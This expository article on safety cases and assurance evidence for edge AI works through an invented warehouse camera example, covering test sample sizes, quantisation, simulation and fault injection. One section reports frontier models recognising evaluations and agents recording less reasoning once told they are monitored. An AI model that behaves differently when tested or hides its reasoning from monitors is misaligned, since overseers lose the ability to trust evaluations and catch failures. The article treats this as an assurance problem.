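# Assurance evidence and safety cases for AI systems, and why safety cases are rare in edge AI

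## Dependability, assurance and AI that runs on devices

Assurance means justifying confidence that a system has a stated property, such as rarely failing in a way that hurts someone. Engineers do this for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the device that produces its data, such as a camera, vehicle or sensor, rather than in a distant data centre. Some of these devices act on a neural network's output without a person checking it first, which raises the question of what would justify trusting them.

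Several older industries usually justify a system's safety with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in given conditions. Edge AI researchers seem to write few of these, and seldom make the full argument in any other form. They more often report a network's accuracy, speed and energy use. Much of their evidence also comes from the laboratory. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, sorted 1,794 studies of cloud and edge systems by evaluation setting and found that work on edge reliability relies mainly on simulations and testbeds. The finding is rough because a language model did much of the sorting and worked from titles and abstracts.

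### An invented warehouse camera

The following example and all its figures are invented. A driverless vehicle carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. A camera on its front feeds a small processor, which runs a neural network that detects people and uses 8 bits for each number. When the network detects a person in the vehicle's path, the processor sends a stop signal to the brakes.

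The maker wants to claim that the camera misses a person in fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000 under stated operating conditions. An encounter begins when a person enters the vehicle's path and ends when the person leaves it or the vehicle stops. A miss is an encounter in which no stop signal goes out early enough for the vehicle to halt before contact. The operating conditions are the places, inputs and uses for which the claim should hold. For example, the claim might cover indoor use at walking pace, with the normal lights on and people upright and at least half visible. It would then not cover someone kneeling behind a pallet during a power cut, and the maker would have to protect that person by other means.

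If the vehicle has 200 encounters a day, a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 means one miss every five days. Whether anyone should accept that depends on what else could keep a miss from injuring someone, such as a bumper switch or a low top speed. The claim about the camera is therefore only one part of the claim that the vehicle is safe.

### Dependability

Most of the vocabulary comes from the 2004 paper *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. They define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". They also give a second definition for deciding particular cases, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. To apply the second definition, someone has to specify how frequent and how severe failures can acceptably be.

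Dependability has five attributes in this scheme:

- Reliability is continuity of correct service. The camera goes on detecting people all through a shift.
- Availability is readiness for correct service. The camera works when the shift starts.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings.
- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, such as a corrupted file of network weights.
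- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications, including the installation of a better network.

Improving one attribute can worsen another. A camera that signals a stop at every shadow will rarely miss a person, but it will also keep the vehicle from delivering most of its pallets, and the staff may eventually switch it off. So each claim has to specify its attribute. The 1-in-1,000 claim is about the reliability of one function, and it matters because safety depends on that function.

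Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which people often mix up in ordinary speech. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. Suppose the camera's supply voltage dips and corrupts one weight in memory. The dip is the fault. The corrupted weight is an error, and so is the lower score that the network then computes for a person. A failure occurs only if no stop signal goes out. Many errors never cause a failure. For example, if the score drops from 0.93 to 0.88 and the detection threshold is 0.5, the vehicle still stops.

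A neural network can miss a person in an unfamiliar uniform even when every circuit and line of code works as its designers intended. This still counts as a failure, because the definition of failure covers specifications that describe the system's function inadequately. The fault probably lies in the training data or the specification, and nobody can trace it to a particular line of code.

The *Report on Edge AI functional and non-functional requirements* (2025), from the EU-funded research network dAIEDGE, defines dependability for real-time edge systems as providing services that users can trust within a time period. A correct detection that arrives half a second too late therefore counts as a failure.

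### Claims, arguments and evidence

A camera can be dependable without being assured, because it may work well without anyone having good grounds to believe that it will. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them only very rarely, with "very rarely" quantified. They welcome work that makes AI more reliable but hold that it is not assurance, which requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound. For example, a training method that halves a camera's misses improves the camera but does not assure it unless someone can defend a limit on the misses that remain.

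The justification consists of claims, argument and evidence. In ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international vocabulary standard for the field, the essential concepts are the claims in an assurance case and the argument and evidence that support them. (An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but can concern any property, such as security.) *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines each part. A claim is a statement, true or false, about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts relevant to the claim. An argument is the rule that leads from what people know or assume to the claim.

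The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out, because a measured result can look like the claim it should support. Suppose the maker runs the network on 10,000 photographs of people and it misses 5, a rate of 1 in 2,000, which is apparently twice as good as the claim requires. But the claim is about encounters, and each encounter produces a series of images. The network could miss one frame in twenty and still detect every person a moment later, or miss only five frames in 10,000 and have all five be consecutive images of the same person. The photographs may also come from a brighter building, and the test may have run on a workstation with the original 32-bit network. For each of these gaps, the maker needs to explain why it does not matter or take another measurement.

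The maker's target is modest by the standards of the field. On Bloomfield and Rushby's admittedly speculative scale, failure rates around one in a thousand call for weak assurance, while fatal aircraft accidents must be kept to rates around one in a billion. Direct testing is demanding even at the weak end of the scale, where they grant that it might seem feasible. The tests have to be a random sample of real use, the test set-up has to reproduce the real environment, each result has to be judged correctly, and someone has to argue that the future will resemble the past.

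### What running on a device changes

Edge AI runs on machines ranging from sensors with a single small chip to phones and local servers. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) separates edge inference, running a model on the device or a nearby server without contacting the cloud, from edge training, in which devices also help train the model. The warehouse camera is an easier case because it only does inference, so its network stays the same between updates.

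*Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) lists the features that distinguish edge systems: distribution over many nodes, limited resources, physical exposure, intermittent connections and mixed hardware. It focuses mostly on security and privacy, but the same features also determine what evidence a maker can collect and how long it stays valid.

Limits on memory and power matter for assurance because safeguards have to share both with the model they check. Memory is the clearest limit. The ESP32-S3, a typical board in *TriCloudEdge* (2026), costs a little over €10 and usually has between 0.5 and 8 megabytes of working memory, plus up to 32 megabytes of flash storage. Phones have far more but can still have too little. *Dora* (2025) gives the example of a language model with 14 billion parameters, which needs over 8 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, when an iPhone 15 Plus has 6.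 *Performance Analysis of Edge and In-Sensor AI Processors* (2026) puts the practical power ceiling for most edge systems at roughly 200 milliwatts, which has to cover sensing, memory access and radio as well as the neural network. That ceiling suits a battery-powered sensor better than a vehicle with a large battery. A second network to cross-check the first, or a recording of what the camera saw before the first network missed something, has to fit in whatever memory the first network leaves free.

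Quantisation, the usual way to make a network fit on a device, stores and computes the network's numbers with fewer bits. A common scheme chooses a scale *s* and an offset *z*, and stores each number *x* as the integer *q* = round(*x*/*s*) + *z*, clipped to the 256 values that 8 bits allow. The processor works with the approximation *s*(*q* − *z*). If the camera's network has 2 million weights, they take up 8 megabytes at 32 bits and 2 at 8 bits. With weights between −1 and 1, the scale is about 0.008, so rounding changes each weight by at most about 0.004. Changes this small usually don't affect a detection, but they can move a score from just above the threshold to just below it. The 8-bit network is strictly a different network from the one the developers trained, so tests of the 32-bit original are evidence about the camera only if somebody shows that the two networks agree on the inputs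 that matter.

Hardware variety causes a similar problem. Pitchai Muthu M, a team lead at the hardware vendor Advantech, argues in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) that many deployment failures start outside the neural network. For example, the camera's software alters the image, heat slows the processor, or a mismatched driver silently disables the chip's accelerator. The paper contains no new measurements, and Advantech has a commercial interest in showing that hardware matters. It cites an experiment by Cidon and colleagues in which 14–17% of images received diverging classifications across one or more models of mobile device. Image compression and processing contributed materially to the divergence. That percentage can't be assumed to hold for industrial cameras, but they also compress and process images. If the warehouse camera's supplier switches to a new image sensor, the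 miss rate may change even though the network stays the same.

Once deployed, the device may stay in use for years. Pitchai Muthu M cites work that found embedded devices more than five years old in current systems, and fleets that mix several generations of hardware. Connections are intermittent, so the device has to act on its own, and Sen and Dasgupta note that central logging suffers. A camera that is offline when it misses somebody may leave no record of the miss. Firmware, the low-level software on the device, may go without patches for long periods, and attackers can get in through the update channel. A new version may fix a known flaw, but it also puts some of the old test results in doubt. People can also tamper with the device on purpose, or knock the camera a few degrees out of line by accident with a forklift.

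### Kinds of evidence

Lee and colleagues derived seven families of evidence for AI safety cases from a review of 112 studies. An older review, *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification* (Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, 2014), found 49 basic types of evidence in 218 studies of safety-critical systems, mostly from before the present wave of AI. The right-hand column below gives rough matches between the two classifications.

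| Family | Definition | For the warehouse camera | Nearest types in Nair and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Facts about behaviour from tests, stress trials or user studies | Misses in staged encounters with the vehicle | Testing results |
| Comparative | Results set beside a human or system baseline | Miss rate next to that of the previous camera | No separate type |
| Model-based | Estimates of risk from probabilistic models or simulations | Chance that a miss ends in a collision | Risk analysis and simulation results |
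| Expert-derived | Structured professional judgement where data are incomplete | Estimate of how often people kneel in the aisles | Inspection and review results, in part |
| Formal | Mathematical proof or analysis showing that a stated property holds | Proof that a slight change in brightness cannot remove a given detection | Theorem proving, model checking and static analysis results |
| Operational | Records from real use, such as logs and monitoring data | Six months of stop signals and near misses | Historical service data |
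| Mechanistic | Explanation of behaviour from the model's inner workings | Analysis of whether the network responds to bodies or to yellow vests | No separate type |

Lee and colleagues deliberately let the families of evidence overlap. Simulation belongs to both the empirical and the model-based family, and proofs about a subsystem count as both formal and mechanistic. The family a piece of evidence belongs to matters less than whether the evidence is independent, recent, reproducible and representative, and how much of the range of operating conditions it covers.

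The research behind the older list focused more on hazards and risk analysis than on testing. In *Classification, Structuring, and Assessment of Evidence For Safety*, Nair and de la Vara found that, of the 171 papers behind an earlier version of the list, 52% covered the causes of hazards and 52% covered the results of risk analysis, with much overlap. (A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the vehicle moving on while a person stands in its path.) Only 2% covered the results of system testing. For AI, Lee and colleagues found that empirical evidence was the most common support for a claim. A plausible reason is that engineers can trace how a conventional design might fail, but mostly have to test a trained network to find out how it behaves. The older percentages reflect what researchers wrote about, though, and 70% of those papers had no validation in real projects,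 with practitioners or on project data, so certifiers may have relied on different evidence.

Nair and colleagues also divide all evidence into information about the product and information about the process that made it, such as development plans and work records. The seven families have no separate place for process information. Lee and colleagues treat conformance to a standard mainly as a type of argument and file approval records under operational evidence. But a careful assessor would also want to see a record showing that two people checked every label in the camera's training data, and because that record is neither a test nor a log from the warehouse, process evidence is an eighth kind.

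## Evidence from tests on data, on the device and in simulation

Most empirical evidence about a neural network starts with a held-out test. The developers set aside part of their data, never use it to train or tune the network, and count the network's mistakes on it at the end. Because the network could not have memorised these examples, the count estimates how often it will be wrong on new examples from the same source.

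That estimate carries over to real use only if the test data played no part in development, the inputs represent the conditions of use, and the labels are right (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*). Developers can easily break the first condition without noticing. If the maker of the warehouse camera tries 40 versions of the network and ships the one that misses the fewest people in the test set, the test set has become part of development, and the winning score is partly luck.

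### How many encounters the claim needs

The maker wants to claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 encounters. If the camera's true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent staged encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The maker needs *n* to be large enough that a camera with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would have no misses at most 5% of the time, which is the conventional threshold. Solving 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so the maker needs 2,995 encounters without a miss.

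After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* for small *p*, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026), some converted networks made the same decision as their originals on all 7,854 test images. Rane's upper bound on their rate of disagreement is 0.04%, which is about 3/7,854.

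The 95% means that a camera with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. A camera that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to meet the target, because that likelihood also depends on how good such cameras usually are.

A good camera can fail a test that allows no misses because of a single miss. If the maker allows one miss, the chance of passing becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and keeping that chance below 5% for a camera that misses 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 encounters. The table compares three plans that give a camera exactly at the limit the same chance of passing.

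| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a camera with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 passes | Chance that a camera with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |

A camera with half the miss rate the claim allows will therefore probably fail all three. The maker also has to choose a plan before starting. If it runs 2,995 encounters, sees one miss and then extends the test to 4,740, a camera with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000 will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

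At 200 encounters a day, 2,995 encounters take 15 days. The maker can stage them or mount the camera on a vehicle with a human driver, but it can't collect them by running an untested vehicle among the staff. The same rule would require three billion trials for the rate of one in a billion that Bloomfield and Rushby give for fatal aircraft accidents.

### Why video frames are not independent trials

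The maker may be tempted to count frames instead of encounters, because a camera running at 30 frames per second records 2,995 frames in about 100 seconds.

The derivation multiplied (1 − *p*) by itself once per trial, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Consecutive frames are not independent. If the network detects a person in one frame, it will almost certainly detect the same person a thirtieth of a second later, in nearly the same pose and light, and if it misses the person, it will probably miss again.

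Suppose the maker has 3,000 frames from 30 encounters, 100 frames from each, and the network makes no mistakes. If all the frames in an encounter succeed or fail together, the maker has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, nearly a hundred times the target. Real frames are a little less alike than this. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of frames per encounter and *r* is the correlation between them. The 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 33 independent ones if the correlation is 0.9, and about 59 if it is 0.5.

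Encounters can also depend on one another. If the same five colleagues stage all 2,995 of them in identical yellow vests, the maker learns very little about how the system responds to anyone else. Kläs and colleagues list autocorrelation, or dependence between successive records, among the faults that can invalidate test data. Calculations made afterwards can't fully correct for this dependence, so the maker has to vary the people, clothing, aisles and times of day from the start, in roughly the proportions expected in the warehouse.

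### Testing the network that will actually run

Suppose the maker has done all of this with the original 32-bit network on a workstation. The vehicle will run a version converted to 8 bits, and developers commonly accept a converted network if its accuracy matches the original's. The following invented counts, for 10,000 images of one person each, show how much that check can miss.

| | 8-bit network detects | 8-bit network misses |
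|---|---|---|
| **32-bit network detects** | 9,740 | 60 |
| **32-bit network misses** | 60 | 140 |

Each network misses 200 people, so both are 98% accurate, but they disagree on 120 images. *HiFA4* (2026), which concerns 4-bit language models, gives a general formula for the change in accuracy: the number of errors fixed minus the number introduced, divided by the number of examples. Here that is (60 − 60)/10,000, or zero, so the change in accuracy does not show the 60 people whom only the 8-bit network misses.

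To reuse the old test, the maker would need a limit on these new misses. The 8-bit network's miss rate can't exceed the original's miss rate plus the rate at which the 8-bit network misses people whom the original detects. The maker could try to show that each of these two rates is below 1 in 2,000, but by the earlier formula that takes 5,990 encounters with neither kind of miss. Testing the 8-bit network directly against the combined limit of 1 in 1,000 takes half as many.

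Rane measured this disagreement in five public networks, four that classify images and one that labels sentences as positive or negative. Rane converted them with four common software tools, following each tool's documentation, and compared every decision with the original's. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every decision, but the 8-bit conversions often did not. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, disagreed with the original on 4.07% of images, yet its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because it fixed 102 errors and introduced 114. In the other hundred or so changes, one wrong answer replaced another.

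In the versions that kept their accuracy, the changes were concentrated on images on which the original's decision was close. In a warehouse, these would probably be images of people who are far away or half hidden, and the maker has good reason to worry about those people. Rane used this pattern to build a check that takes little work. Before converting a network, the developer picks the 200 images on which the original's decision was closest, then flags any converted version that changes the decision on even one of them. The check flagged all 40 image-classifier versions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions and none of the 27 that changed no decisions. But 0.5% is five times the camera's allowance for misses, so the check is more useful for rejecting bad conversions than for approving good ones.

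Before the main runs, Rane had also registered a prediction that close decisions would account for the changes in every 8-bit conversion. The prediction was wrong for MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, two networks designed for small devices. Their 8-bit versions changed confident decisions as well as close ones, and lost between 2.6 and 84 percentage points of accuracy, which an ordinary accuracy check would at least detect.

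Converting the same network twice can also give different results. The conversion tool sets its scales by running a small sample of images through the network. Two 8-bit builds of ResNet-50, made with different samples of 256 images, differed on 3.44% of decisions. The maker should therefore test the exact file it will ship.

It is uncertain how far these percentages apply to the camera. Rane used x86 processors, the kind found in PCs, rather than phones, and the image classifiers chose among 1,000 classes, which allows more near-ties than a choice between "person" and "no person". The best 8-bit version of the sentence classifier, which has two possible answers, changed only 0.26% of decisions. That is still more than 1 in 1,000, though a changed decision about one sentence is not the same as a missed encounter.

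In language models too, quantization can change individual answers while overall accuracy barely moves. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that an 8-bit build of a 27-billion-parameter model changed 520 decisions with no measurable loss of accuracy. Of these, 241 got worse, 208 got better and 71 went from one wrong answer to another. Some of these changes are noise, since switching only the software that ran the model changed about 155 decisions. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model changed 5.0% of its answers at 8 bits, while its accuracy went from 49.6% to 49.5%.

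A network's output can depend on the processor as well as the model file. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit network with the same scales on several kinds of hardware, including edge devices. Two processors agreed on all 1,000 test images if they used the same integer kernel, the low-level routine that multiplies and rounds the 8-bit numbers. Pairs with different kernels agreed on only 958 to 965. With the 32-bit network, every pair Shin measured agreed on all 1,000. Shin had one unit of each device, so the exact counts may not hold for whole product lines.

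In a common safety design, two different processors compute the same answer, and a mismatch triggers a safe stop. With an 8-bit network, two healthy processors could disagree on about 4% of inputs, so the system could stop when neither processor is faulty.

Shin also found a much worse failure, in which a Qualcomm chip ignored the scales in the file and accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005 with no error message. The compiler for another vendor's chip rejected the same kind of file, which is safer because nobody can ship the result by accident.

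The maker can deal with much of this by replaying recorded encounters through the final file on the target device. Replay is inexpensive, and the maker can repeat it after every update. It doesn't test the lens, the image sensor or the brake signal, so some encounters must still be staged physically with the complete vehicle. Other kinds of test are needed to check whether the stop signal arrives in time and what happens when the hardware is faulty.

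### Benchmarks and stress tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs and scoring rules that anyone can use, so it is useful for comparing networks. If network A makes fewer errors than network B on the same images, the maker has a reason to start with A. The score does not bound misses in the warehouse, because nobody sampled the images there.

*Tiny Machine Learning and On-Device Inference* (Heydari and Mahmoud, 2025) lists accuracy, latency, memory use and power consumption as the four most common measures for AI on very small devices. Shin points out that the standard benchmarks for edge devices let each entrant quantise the network for its own hardware, and that they score each device by itself. These benchmarks don't measure whether two devices give the same answers.

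Scores also depend on details that people rarely report. On ImageNet, the standard image classification dataset, Shin found that a subset of 1,000 images overstated accuracy by an average of 9.77 percentage points compared with the full set of 50,000. Accuracy differed by 1.07 points between two ways of resizing and cropping the images, while quantisation lowered it by only 0.12 points. When a table ranks 8-bit networks by tenths of a point, differences in resizing and cropping could easily account for the order.

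A good average over a fixed dataset can also hide poor performance in one part of it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) raises this weakness in current AI validation. For example, if 1 in 20 of the maker's 2,995 encounters involves a half-hidden person, there are about 150 such encounters. If the system misses nobody in those 150, the sample-size formula shows only that its miss rate for half-hidden people is below about 2%.

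In robustness tests, the maker looks for such weak spots by making recorded encounters darker, blurrier or noisier in steps and noting where the misses begin. Playing 500 encounters at ten levels of brightness gives 5,000 runs but only 500 independent encounters, for the same reason that frames don't count as trials. The useful result is the brightness at which the camera starts to miss people. The maker can write that level into the operating conditions and fit a light sensor that stops the vehicle below it.

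Adversarial tests search for the input changes that cause the worst errors, such as a printed pattern on a vest that hides its wearer from the network. A successful search proves that a weakness exists, while a failed one shows only that this method found none in the computing time it was given. Neither result gives a failure rate, because the inputs are not a random sample. The maker would also have to judge whether anyone in the warehouse is likely to wear such a vest. The 8-bit network needs its own search because it is a different network.

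### Simulation and rare scenarios

Simulation is the obvious alternative for encounters that are too dangerous or too rare to stage often. Safety standards also give developers reasons to use it. Hodge and colleagues cite ISO 21448, which requires developers to identify triggering conditions, the specific circumstances in which a system falls short and a hazard follows. They also cite PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, which calls for synthetic edge cases (rare scenarios at the boundary of the operating conditions) to find gaps in the data and the model.

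These scenarios are hard to write by hand because hazards often depend on combinations. An obstacle in one place may be harmless unless a second obstacle stands somewhere in particular. Hodge and colleagues automate the search with language models that run on a laptop:

1. A language model reads the safety requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and writes scenarios in a structured text format.
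2. A second, independent language model criticises each scenario, so that the first can refine it.
3. A simulator runs the refined scenarios and records measurements.
4. The framework then either generates variations on the edge cases it has found or tries something new.
5. At the end, a cluster analysis groups the results to identify what the system handles badly and which conditions trigger it.

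For the warehouse, the method might generate a scenario in which a person steps out from behind a pallet just as another vehicle's headlights shine into the camera. Hodge and colleagues report that it finds more edge cases and hazards in simulation than baseline methods do. An assessor can trace each result to a scenario and a requirement, and so see how the developers looked for problems and what they found.

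The method looks for trouble on purpose, so the proportion of generated scenarios that end badly is not a failure rate. To calculate one, the maker has to know how often each kind of scenario occurs. Suppose headlights shine into the camera in 1 encounter in 500, and the camera then misses the person 1 time in 5. That adds 1 miss in 2,500 encounters, which is 40% of the allowance. The maker can use a simulator to estimate how often the camera misses the person in headlights, but needs data from the warehouse to know how often headlights shine into the camera. Some hazards may also be missing from both language models' output, which is limited by their training and the written descriptions.

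Hodge and colleagues accept that simulation must represent the real world accurately for the tests to be valid, but they also cite work in which even a crude simulator exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. This is consistent, because a simulator can be less accurate when it is used to find a failure than when it is used to rule one out. If the simulated camera misses someone, the maker can recreate the scene in the warehouse and check. When it misses nobody, there is no failure to recreate, and the maker has to rely on how accurately the simulator reproduces headlights, lens flare and sensor noise.

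The maker can test the simulator by staging the same encounters in simulation and in the real world. The outcomes have to match encounter by encounter, not just in overall miss rate, for the same reason that equal accuracy was not enough for the 8-bit network. Even if 200 pairs all match, the upper bound on the mismatch rate is about 1.5%, fifteen times the camera's target. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 real encounters, which the maker could use to test the camera directly. Simulation is therefore a poor way to establish the camera's miss rate, though it is good for finding failures.

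### Models that recognise a test

A large general-purpose model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this combination evaluation awareness. The warehouse camera does not have this problem, because its network turns pixels into scores and nothing in it represents the purpose of a test.

The institute published new findings on December 2, 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

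A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% does not measure distorted results. Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, a gap that cheema (2026) criticises in the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. There is some evidence that behaviour can shift. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they were told they were being monitored.

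If the system behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, a larger test sample won't help. Three thousand runs without a failure would put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate in tests, but no bound on the rate in ordinary use.

### Adding faulty labels and outside use to the claim

The camera calculation so far assumes that every test record is correct and that the camera never leaves its operating conditions. Kläs and colleagues replace both assumptions with numbers. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on German roads, and they want 99.99% confidence that it misses a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. If the test data are perfect and the component stays within its tested conditions, 100,000 independent images of stop signs can support this claim as long as the component misses fewer than 149.

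The car may also be used outside the tested conditions, for example if it crosses into France or if Germany redesigns its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of all such conditions, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the component always fails there. If *t* is the upper bound on the failure probability from the test and *u* is the probability of use outside the tested conditions, the overall failure probability is at most *t*(1 − *u*) + *u*. With *u* at 0.05%, *t* can be at most about 0.15% if the overall failure probability is to stay within 0.2%.

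They again assume the worst about wrong labels, that each one conceals a real failure. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, 0.1% has to be added to the measured failure rate. In the simple case without outside use, the test must then have fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. With outside use as well, the test has to show a rate of at most 0.05%, a quarter of the original target.

The developers can recover some of this with checks that run during operation. In the example, a monitor flags 85 of about 200 failures (42.5%), but at 99.99% confidence the developers can count on it to flag only about 30%. They can also use satellite positioning to detect that the car has left Germany. Kläs and colleagues do not give numerical credit to more general detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of such inputs to test them on. They still recommend these detectors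 as a last line of defence.

The figures in the stop-sign example are illustrative, and Kläs and colleagues had not yet tried the method on real applications, but it is easy to apply to the warehouse camera. The maker's claim covers only the stated operating conditions, whereas the warehouse's owner cares about every encounter. Suppose 1 encounter in 5,000 falls outside the conditions, because someone is kneeling or the lights have failed. To keep the overall rate below 1 in 1,000, the maker needs about 3,740 encounters without a miss instead of 2,995. If 1 test record in 2,500 is also wrong, for instance because a reviewer marked a late stop as a success, the number rises to about 7,500.

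The least certain number is the share of encounters outside the operating conditions. Kläs and colleagues say that it usually can't come from statistics alone and needs deliberately pessimistic expert estimates. The share can also be too high for any number of clean tests to support the claim. If people kneel behind pallets in 1 encounter in 1,000, for example, the worst-case assumption uses up the whole allowance.

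## Evidence from injected faults and timing measurements

A camera that has passed every test on data can still fail when a memory cell flips, dust settles on the lens or another program takes up processor time. Waiting for such events could take years, so engineers cause them on purpose. They call this fault injection, a term that covers two quite different practices.

Some engineers corrupt the input by adding blur, noise or a smear of dirt to an image, then run an intact network on it. Others corrupt the hardware state by flipping a bit in a weight, an activation (an intermediate result computed for one image) or a register (a tiny store inside the processor), and run the network on an ordinary image. A network that copes with fog may still fail after one flipped bit, so success on corrupted images is hardly evidence that a network tolerates hardware faults. *Hardware faults that matter*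 (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) excludes corrupted images, treating them as difficult inputs rather than a vulnerability of the model.

### Corrupted images on a warehouse robot

In *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection*, Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg (2026) corrupted images recorded by a robot as it followed a line of black tape through an indoor warehouse. The robot carried a camera and a Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. A language model wrote 7,950 fault scenarios, such as fog, motion blur or a failing camera, and an image generator applied them to the recordings, producing about 350,000 degraded images.

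The Jetson Nano ran three object detectors from the widely used YOLO family on these images. In the table, retention is the share of baseline objects that a detector still found. Latency is the processing time per image, and 95% of images took no longer than the figure shown.

| Detector | Average retention | 95th-percentile latency | Change in that latency from baseline | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
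| YOLOv10s | 89.2% | 29.5 ms | about +1.7 ms | about 0 W |
| YOLOv11s | 91.7% | 27.0 ms | about −0.8 ms | about 0.9 W |
| YOLO2026n | 92.4% | 26.6 ms | about −0.9 ms | about 1.4 W |

Pasandideh and colleagues call YOLO2026n the strongest candidate for safety-critical use, but it still lost about one object in 13. As with scenarios generated for a simulator, the maker of the warehouse camera cannot treat that share as a miss rate, but could use the worst images to choose conditions to stage.

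The steady latencies are weaker evidence than they seem. A detector of this kind does nearly the same arithmetic on a foggy image as on a clear one, so fog was unlikely to slow it down. The hardware also worked normally throughout; "hardware" in the title refers to measurements of power, memory, temperature and processor use.

### The steps of a hardware campaign

To find out how faulty hardware affects the camera, the maker first chooses which faults to imitate, known as the fault model. The usual choice is a fault in a single bit, which may be flipped for one image or permanently stuck at 0 or 1.

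Next, the maker lists where such a fault could occur. The camera's 2 million 8-bit weights alone contain 16 million bits that could flip. With the scale of 0.008 from the earlier example, flipping the lowest bit of a weight changes the weight by 0.008, while flipping the highest bit changes it by about 1, as much as the largest weight in the network.

The maker also has to decide how to inject the faults. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) compares the options. Software injection is cheap and possible before the chip exists, but it is the least accurate. Simulating the circuit captures more detail, but it is slow and needs a low-level model of the hardware. Putting the real device in a radiation beam is the most realistic option, but it needs a special facility.

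In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) ran small 8-bit and 4-bit image classifiers on an Arm Cortex-M3, a simple embedded processor much like the camera's. They used a debugger to flip bits in the model weights on the board, adding flips without undoing earlier ones until the classification of some image changed. They then restored the weights and repeated this until they had 100 such errors for every layer.

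After each injection, the maker compares the output with a fault-free run on the same image. The correct label is a poor reference here, because the network makes some mistakes without any fault. The result of the comparison falls into one of these classes:

- The fault has no visible effect on the camera's decision.
- The program crashes, hangs or produces an impossible number, so that a simple monitor can notice and stop the vehicle.
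- The program carries on normally with a wrong output. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

For the camera, the dangerous outcome is silent corruption, which can be severe. Qutub and colleagues flipped single bits in three object detectors that used 32-bit floating-point numbers. In the worst images, one flip added more than 100 false detections or removed about 90% of the correct ones. They also show that average precision, the standard score for object detectors, can hide this damage. Even many low-confidence false detections barely change the score, but a vehicle might brake for each one.

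### How many faults to inject

Trying all 16 million flips on thousands of images would take too long, so the maker injects a random sample. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, worked out how many faults a campaign needs for a given error and confidence. For a large number of possible faults, the formula is

*n* = *t*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²

where *p* is the share of faults that are critical, *e* is the margin of error and *t* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The maker doesn't know *p* in advance and can assume 0.5, the value that requires the most injections. For a margin of 1 percentage point, *n* = 1.96² × 0.25/0.01² = 9,604. Allowing for the fact that there are only 16 million possible faults lowers this by about six.

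Suppose 192 of the 9,604 injected faults are critical, meaning they make the camera miss a person it would otherwise have detected. The estimate is then 2%, with a margin of only about 0.3 percentage points because *p* is far from 0.5.

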